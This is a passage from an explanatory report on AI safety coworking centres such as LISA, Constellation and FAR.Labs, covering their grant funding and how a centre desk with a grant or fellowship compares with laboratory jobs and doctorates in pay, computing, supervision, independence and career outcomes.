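| LISA | £1,268,000 in March 2025 (about $1.65 million) | General support |
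| FAR.AI | $280,000 | FAR.Labs |
| Constellation | $3 million in June 2023 | Office space |
| Constellation | $3.2 million, after June 2023 | General support |
| Constellation | $16.75 million in two grants | Programmes and operating expenses |

These add up to about $26.7 million, of which Constellation received 86 per cent. But much of its money was for things other than desks. According to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*, the two largest grants covered research, workshops, residencies and fellowships as well as running costs. At Astra's rates, the stipends and computing for 50 fellows would come to almost $6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation General Support* gives no such list for its $3.2 million, so we can't work out a cost per desk from these grants.

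LISA received about $3.4 million across its four grants. Open Philanthropy gave the £640,000 specifically for the coworking space, but described the $237,000 as general support, which LISA could spend more freely. The March 2025 grant, which Open Philanthropy also described as general support, was by far the largest. On its own, it would have paid for about 16 months of LISA's original basic budget, or less than nine months of the budget with subsidised space.

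LISA's accounts show how little cash a centre can have in reserve. On 30 June 2024, according to Endole, the company had £25,770 in the bank. Its basic budget was about £80,000 a month, so the cash would have lasted about ten days. LISA had £517,000 in total assets, which may have included deposits or money that others owed it, and £214,000 in liabilities, so it was not necessarily in trouble. The £563,600 grant came in July, but a delay of a few weeks could have been serious. Endole's summary gives no turnover, so outsiders can't tell how much of LISA's income came from fees.

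FAR.Labs has relied less on grants, going by the published figures. Good Ventures lists $280,000 for it, about $9,300 for each of the roughly 30 members it had in late 2023. At that time it was running at cost or a slight loss, and it wanted members to eventually cover the cost of the whole office. Its anchor organisations presumably make this easier.

Mox has had a different set of donors. It received about $500,000 through Manifund, where Chen also works, and $300,000 from the individual donor Craig Falls and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later added $20,000. One reader of Mox's appeal asked why Coefficient Giving wasn't funding it fully. Mox has had to find more of its money elsewhere, and it now probably earns more from users than it receives from donors.

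### Relying on one grantmaker

A large grantmaker can save a centre a lot of fundraising work. One application may bring in enough money for a year or more, so staff can look after the building instead of writing appeals. A grantmaker that funds several centres can also compare their budgets, which residents and small donors can't easily do.

A centre that relies on one grantmaker may have to close even if it is otherwise healthy. The grantmaker may change its priorities, lose money or take too long to reply. The centre will still owe rent, and its residents may have moved cities to be there. LISA asked donors for at least 12 months of funding at a time because its members needed stability.

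Fees protect a centre against funding cuts less than they seem to, because residents often pay them out of grants. A centre might get half its income from Coefficient Giving and half from members' fees, but if Coefficient Giving also funded the members who paid 60 per cent of those fees, 80 per cent of the centre's income would depend on it. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, the centre would lose its grant and those members' fees at the same time. Sharing a funder can also make residents reluctant to disagree with it.

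Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has sometimes used offices it funds. In 2023 it gave Constellation $3 million for its office. Professionals from about 20 organisations used the space, including, as the grantmaker disclosed, some of its own staff. Those staff probably knew from experience whether the office worked well, which few funders do, but they also had a personal reason to want it to stay open. A rival centre applying for the same money had no comparable advantage.

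Smaller donors have similar conflicts. Becker had planned to give $20,000 to $40,000 to Mox or Manifund, but he lived with Chen and with Mox's director, Rachel Shu, and decided that a donation might complicate any future work with them. Instead, he wrote a public case for funding Mox. The field is small, so the people who know a centre well enough to judge it are often its users, friends or former staff.

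A centre could protect itself by keeping enough money in reserve to close slowly. Six months of Mox's recent spending would be $780,000. Six months of LISA's basic budget would be about £480,000, while its accounts show net assets of £303,000. A six-month reserve would give residents more time to find other desks than the eight weeks Lightcone's users had. Donors may dislike leaving money in a bank when it could be paying researchers, so a grantmaker that is a centre's main source of income could instead promise a final six months of funding whenever it decides to stop. It would then pay only if the centre needed the money.

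## How the centres compare with large laboratories and academic groups

A desk at a centre comes without a salary or research budget, so the fair comparison is between a desk combined with a grant or fellowship, a job at a large laboratory, and a doctorate or research post at a university.

### Pay and security

Laboratories pay by far the most. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year, plus equity, for AI safety research. For a research post paid in pounds, Anthropic has offered £250,000 to £270,000. Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students* reports that UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, set its minimum doctoral stipend for 2026–27 at £23,805 in London. Vanguard's *UK to raise minimum stipend for PhD students to N40m* (2026) gives the minimum elsewhere as £21,805. The stipend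 is tax-free, but even the bottom of Anthropic's sterling range is, before tax, more than ten times the London rate.

Fellowship pay at the centres falls between that of large laboratories and academic groups. Constellation runs the Berkeley workspace for Anthropic's Fellows Program, which pays $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months. Astra pays $42,000 over five months. People who win their own grants may get less. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported Hoagy Cunningham's first period of independent research, made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. The grants averaged about $37,000, though some will have covered only a few months or a single project.

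Doctoral students are paid the least but have three or four years of funding, while fellows on good stipends have to start looking for their next post almost as soon as their research gets going. Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its staff but not for its fellows, who must already have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Astra offers only support and guidance with visas. Researchers who need a visa may therefore find a university place easier to take up, despite the lower pay.

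### Computing power and unreleased models

The gap in computing is wider than the gap in pay. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* reported in 2024 that academics with any access to GPUs, the chips used for most AI research, typically had between one and eight, while industry researchers might have thousands. In the same week, Princeton announced it would buy 300 of the best chips then available and Meta announced it would buy 350,000. The gap has probably grown since, because *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) put yearly growth at 18 per cent for university computing clusters and 78 per cent for industry's, which would more than triple the ratio between them in three years.

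It is less clear how much limited computing power holds researchers back. *Resource Democratization* reports a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who were more concerned about finding talent and data than about computing, with few differences between universities and companies. But the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a 2024 survey in which a large majority of academic AI researchers said they couldn't run the experiments they wanted. Both results could be right, because researchers with little computing power tend to choose questions that need little of it, and then worry about other things.

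Centres don't normally provide computing. FAR.AI is a partial exception. According to *What's New at FAR.AI*, it set up a cluster for its staff and partner organisations, though a lone resident of FAR.Labs may not have access. Astra gives each fellow doing experimental work about $15,000 a month for computing, and Anthropic's fellows get about the same. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per advanced chip, $15,000 would rent about eight chips running day and night for a month. That would put a fellow at the top of the usual academic range but far below an employee of a large laboratory.

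Even fellows with a large laboratory's funding and mentors usually don't get access to its unreleased models, and study the same models as outsiders. Anthropic's alignment researchers help to assess models before release, but its fellows mainly use models that anyone can download or reach through a public interface. OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship with workspace at Constellation, mentors from the company and credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems.

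Governments can sometimes negotiate more access to large laboratories than a centre can, because a centre has much less to bargain with. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. Limited access matters a great deal to researchers testing whether a safety method still works after the training of the largest models, and very little to theorists. It matters somewhat for interpretability, since researchers can examine the inside of an open model, but the newest closed models may work differently.

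### Topics, supervision and independence

Anthropic describes its researchers as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts", and in its alignment job advertisement it favours people who prefer fast collaborative projects to long solo ones. This is a reasonable way to use thousands of chips, but it gives new employees less freedom to pursue their own theories. A doctoral student with a theory needs only one willing supervisor, who can be hard to find if nobody in the department works on AI safety.

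A resident with her own grant can study whatever the funder agreed to. Fellows have less freedom. In Astra's experimental stream, according to Constellation, host organisations pitch projects to the fellows, who choose one with their mentors. In return, each fellow meets weekly with a senior researcher and, separately, with a research manager. Positions with the most freedom therefore tend to come with the least help, and an ordinary resident may have no supervisor.

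Some topics suit none of these settings. FAR.AI says it chooses agendas that are too large for individual academics or independent researchers but don't match the interests of companies, and it employs a research team to work on them. A desk in a shared office wouldn't help much with such an agenda, because it needs several people working on the same problem, and the other researchers in the office have their own projects.

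Employees of a laboratory can publish, but the company has commercial and security reasons to keep some results private. Universities expect publication, and peer review catches at least some mistakes. Residents of the centres choose what to publish and whether to publish at all. People on structured programmes at the centres do publish, and over 80 per cent of Anthropic's earlier fellows produced papers. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 people in London, Berkeley and elsewhere, of whom 75 per cent published results in some form, including forum posts and code. Conferences accepted 57 per cent of that published work. On those figures, about 43 per cent of the group had work that passed a conference's review.

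Commercial independence is a matter of degree. A laboratory employee with equity is better off when the company does well, which may make it harder to conclude that its main product is too dangerous to sell. University researchers don't have that problem in the same form, but some take company money. The AI Safety Fund, for example, had over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors for safety research and independent testing, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Centres host company fellows, and most have funding from a grantmaker. *Astra Fellowship* names 34 strategy and governance mentors, 13 of whom worked at Coefficient Giving. A fellow there may be free to criticise OpenAI but hesitate to criticise her mentor's employer.

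### Credentials and speed

Of the three, only academic groups offer a formal qualification, the doctorate, which is also valued outside AI safety. Laboratories give it less weight than one might expect. In its alignment advertisement, Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and says that candidates don't need formal credentials, and OpenAI says it puts research ability ahead of credentials when choosing fellows.

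Training programmes have become an informal qualification instead. In summer 2026 MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, so a place is evidence of ability. Among alumni who answered its 2025 survey, 32 credited the programme with better skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary and mostly reached people who had done well. Residence at a centre probably helps in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence of ability than a selective programme or a degree.

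A grant can be the quickest way to begin. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time in 2022–23 was 29 days. But one applicant commented on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had waited about four months and sent two emails without a reply. At the time, the fund had put roughly the lowest-ranked 40 per cent of its fundable applications on hold. The fund is now closing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduces a successor that is open to individuals, aims to reply quickly and will start with about $1 million. That would pay for 27 grants of the old fund's average size.

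Fellowships take longer to start. Astra's applications closed on 26 September 2025 and the programme began 101 days later, on 5 January. OpenAI's applications closed on 3 May 2026 for a start on 14 September. Doctorates usually begin in the autumn after a winter application, so a researcher who has an idea at the wrong time of year can wait most of a year to start work on it.

| | Large laboratory | University | Centre, with a grant or fellowship |
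|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $350,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity (Anthropic, alignment research) | At least £23,805 a year, tax-free (doctoral student, London, 2026–27) | $8,400 a month (Astra); about $16,700 a month (Anthropic's fellows); grants vary |
| Length | Open-ended | Three or four years for a British doctorate | Four or five months for these fellowships; often a year for a grant |
| Computing | Up to thousands of chips | Typically one to eight chips (2024) | None by default; about $15,000 a month on Astra's experimental stream |
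| Unreleased models | Available for some safety work | Only by agreement | Rarely, even for company fellows |
| Choice of topic | Within a few large projects | Whatever a supervisor will accept | Free on one's own grant; narrower on a fellowship |
| Supervision | Managers and a team | One supervisor for years | None by default; weekly on Astra |
| Publication | Subject to the company's interests | Expected, with peer review | Up to the researcher or programme |
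| Commercial independence | Low | Fairly high, less so with company grants | Varies with the funder and fellowship |
| Credentials | Degree or equivalent experience to enter; a well-known employer on leaving | Good degree to enter; a doctorate on leaving | Record or reference to enter; contacts on leaving |
| Time to start | Depends on vacancies | Usually the next autumn | About a month for a grant decision in 2022–23; three to six months for a fellowship |

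### What each setting does best

The case for a laboratory is strongest if dangerous behaviour appears first in the newest models. A safety method is of little use until somebody builds it into the training of a real system, and only employees can do that. According to BCG, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2026, industry produces more than 90 per cent of notable frontier models. An engineer at one of these companies who discovers that a monitoring method fails can have colleagues fix it within days, while an outsider may learn about the failure months later or not at all.

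Universities have the advantage on problems that take years and whose importance nobody can predict. A student can spend two years learning the mathematics, abandon a first approach and still finish with a thesis. Peer reviewers outside the AI safety community may also object to assumptions that everyone at a centre shares. If donors lose interest in AI safety, or the fortunes behind the new funding shrink, a person with a doctorate will find it easier to work on something else.

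A centre is best for an idea that no employer or supervisor wants yet. It lets someone start within weeks and find out cheaply whether the idea deserves further work. But researchers must find money, a mentor and computing elsewhere, and many can't find all three. The case for a centre is therefore strong for a fairly small group of people who can choose a good question alone and have the connections to get help with it.

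### A graduate with an unfashionable idea

Suppose a researcher finishes a training programme in London and thinks that a model trained by several teachers with conflicting wishes will accept correction more readily than a model trained by one. Her mentor finds the idea odd, and no laboratory has a team working on it. She could run a first test on small open models in about six months, with £14,000 of computing.

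A laboratory offers her £250,000 a year to work on monitoring AI agents. She would learn quickly from strong engineers, and might eventually persuade them to test her idea on a far larger model than she could afford. But she would be hired to work on something else, and might not get to her idea for years.

A university offers her a doctorate starting next October, with a stipend of £23,805 a year, or about £95,000 over four years if it doesn't rise. Her supervisor works on a related problem and is happy for her to begin with the unusual idea. If it fails, she can change topic and keep her funding.

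Her other choice is a one-year grant of £70,000. She would keep £45,000 to live on, pay £11,000 for a desk at a centre and spend the remaining £14,000 on computing. She could begin in January, but by September she would have to apply for whatever came next, which leaves about nine months of undisturbed research. She would also need to find a senior researcher willing to read her results, since the centre wouldn't assign her one.

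The laboratory job is probably best for her own career. If the idea has a one in ten chance of looking promising after the first test, then nine times out of ten she will have given up about £205,000 before tax to learn that she was wrong. The field's interests are different, because a donor who funded ten people like her would spend £700,000 for, on average, one promising new agenda. The total is less than three years' salary for one person at the laboratory, and a laboratory or a supervisor might never have tested most of the ten ideas.

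Her choice should also depend on what the test requires. If it needed the internal records of a large training run, a grant would be useless, and if it needed three years of mathematics, she should take the doctorate. Since it needs only small models and a few months, she could accept the university place and ask for a shorter grant to cover January to September. She would then start the doctorate knowing whether the idea was worth a thesis. The main risk is losing the laboratory salary, since the laboratory might not hold its offer open that long.

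### Arrangements that mix the settings

Many people avoid the choice by belonging to two settings at once. According to Fox and colleagues, LISA's early users included remote-working researchers from Oxford and Cambridge and staff of Anthropic. A doctoral student who works at a centre keeps her supervisor and degree, and if nobody in her department works on AI safety, she gains people nearby who do. Constellation's Visiting Fellowship is similar. It pays no stipend, so it suits people who already have a salary, and Constellation expects them to be in the office at least three days a week on average.

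Astra combines these settings differently. Constellation provides the building, research managers and career help, while the mentors come from elsewhere. The experimental stream listed 11 mentors, including five from Redwood Research and three from Anthropic or OpenAI. The laboratory mentors took part through their own companies' fellowships, run in collaboration with Constellation. Fellows in Britain can use LISA as a second base. Experimental fellows receive about $23,000 a month in stipend and computing, and during the programme they have most of what independent researchers usually lack. Afterwards they have to look for a job or a grant again, with Constellation's help.

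The Alignment Project instead sends money and computing power to researchers wherever they work. The AI Security Institute runs it with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the Alignment Project had over £27 million available by February 2026 and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. That is about £450,000 per project if the first round used all the money, but the real average may be lower because a second round was due that summer.

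The AI Security Institute says individual awards in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and it can also provide cloud computing and an expert to discuss the work with. The institute's *The Alignment Project* invites applications from everyone, including people new to the subject. An academic group could therefore get much of what Astra offers without anyone moving to Berkeley. It wouldn't get an office shared with other alignment researchers, but a grant-holder near London could get that by renting a desk at LISA.

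OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project. Passing the money through a government institute gives researchers more distance from the companies than a company fellowship would, because a researcher whose results embarrassed OpenAI would not be asking her mentor's employer for the next grant. Of the seven advisers the government named, five hold university posts, one runs Redwood Research and one works at Google DeepMind.

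### An alternative to the laboratories, or a route into them?

The career figures mostly cover people from programmes at or near the centres, and the programmes published most of these figures to attract applicants. Constellation says that over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at places including Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80 per cent of MATS alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10 per cent have helped to found AI safety start-ups. Neither set of figures shows how many of these people work at large laboratories rather than elsewhere.

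The route into a laboratory is clearest for Anthropic's fellows, over 40 per cent of whom have received a full-time offer from the company. But Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in a job there, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary residents. Constellation quotes four people praising its programmes, one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Redwood. GovAI, which also trains people for policy work, reported alumni going to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute.

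About five months after the MATS extension of spring 2024, 61 per cent of its participants worked full-time on AI safety, and 33 per cent were pursuing independent research. For the independent researchers, a centre could be a real alternative to a laboratory, but it could also be a place to work while looking for a job. The figures don't show how many had applied for jobs and failed to get one.

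LISA's founders counted a job in industry as a success, but they also wanted alumni to reach important positions in universities and government. They thought some of these people would otherwise have had careers outside AI safety.

The people who ran the Lightcone Offices thought similar moves might be harmful. They told a reader that getting people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic had been a huge part of the offices' work, and that both companies were central to an extremely damaging race. They gave no names or numbers. Ben Pace compared his position to running a company's recruitment department well while the company sold an unethical product. He could like his own department and still be responsible for what it helped the company do.

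One reader, who helped to build the field in France, asked why Lightcone hadn't simply stopped sending people to the companies, since people he worked with cared about AI risk and didn't want to speed the companies up. The question applies to any centre. Staff could keep providing desks while refusing to recruit for a laboratory or host its fellowship, though they couldn't stop a resident from answering a job advertisement. Another reader thought that researchers could solve alignment by experimenting on real systems and correcting what went wrong. That would be a reason to want many safety researchers where those systems are, but a weaker one for someone who expects the first serious failure to be irreversible.

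Chris looked up 647 fellowship participants and alumni and estimated that about 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found three early alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from vast amounts of text, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve safety.

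If these numbers are about right, direct work on capabilities accounts for little of the group's overall effect. Suppose 500 of Chris's group work on AI safety and each does one unit of good. The 30 others would each have to do about 17 units of harm to cancel it out. But the Lightcone team also worried that safety staff could help a company by making its products easier to sell or its plans look responsible. If that is common, many of the 500 should be counted as doing harm.

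It is also becoming harder for a centre to distinguish safety research from other AI research. By April 2026, Anthropic's fellowship had streams in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does well) and the performance of machine-learning systems, as well as in safety and security (Opportunity Desk, 2026). Work in the first two streams can make models more capable. If Constellation recruits and houses those fellows too, its donors might want to know how much of its support goes to work other than safety research.

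LISA's position seems right for people who join teams that can delay or change a model, and who would otherwise have left AI safety. It is weaker for a resident with a neglected agenda, who may have to drop it when she joins. A centre could find out how often this happens by asking departing residents what they will work on next, and asking again a year later.

### When a tenant outgrows the centre

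Organisations leave centres too, and a centre that helps its tenants grow may eventually lose its best ones. Suppose a place at a centre costs $14,000 a year. A team that rents its own office might pay $10,000 a desk, plus $100,000 for someone to run it. With ten people, the private office costs $60,000 more a year than the centre. The costs are equal at 25 people. Above that, the team saves money by leaving, and its staff have enough colleagues to talk to without the centre.

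The clearest example is FAR.AI, which was a tenant of the Lightcone Offices and later ran its own centre, FAR.Labs. It had 12 full-time staff by late 2023, about a year and a half after its founding. By then, AI Impacts and MATS, which had both used the Lightcone Offices, were also at FAR.Labs. Growth wasn't the only reason FAR.AI moved, since the Lightcone Offices were closing, but it had become large enough to host other organisations.

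Apollo Research, one of LISA's first tenants, may be a similar case in London. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has said that the company almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Apollo shares a building with LISA, and its lease would show whether it has its own rooms there or still rents LISA's.

Where a growing tenant moves matters to LISA's other residents. If Apollo has its own rooms in the same building, they can still meet its staff on the stairs and perhaps at lunch, and LISA loses only the rent. If a large tenant moves across the city, LISA loses the rent and newcomers lose the experienced people most likely to advise or hire them. Fox and colleagues said they wanted a larger office partly because their members' needs were growing. A centre with a larger office can keep successful tenants for longer, but it has more empty desks when one of them leaves.
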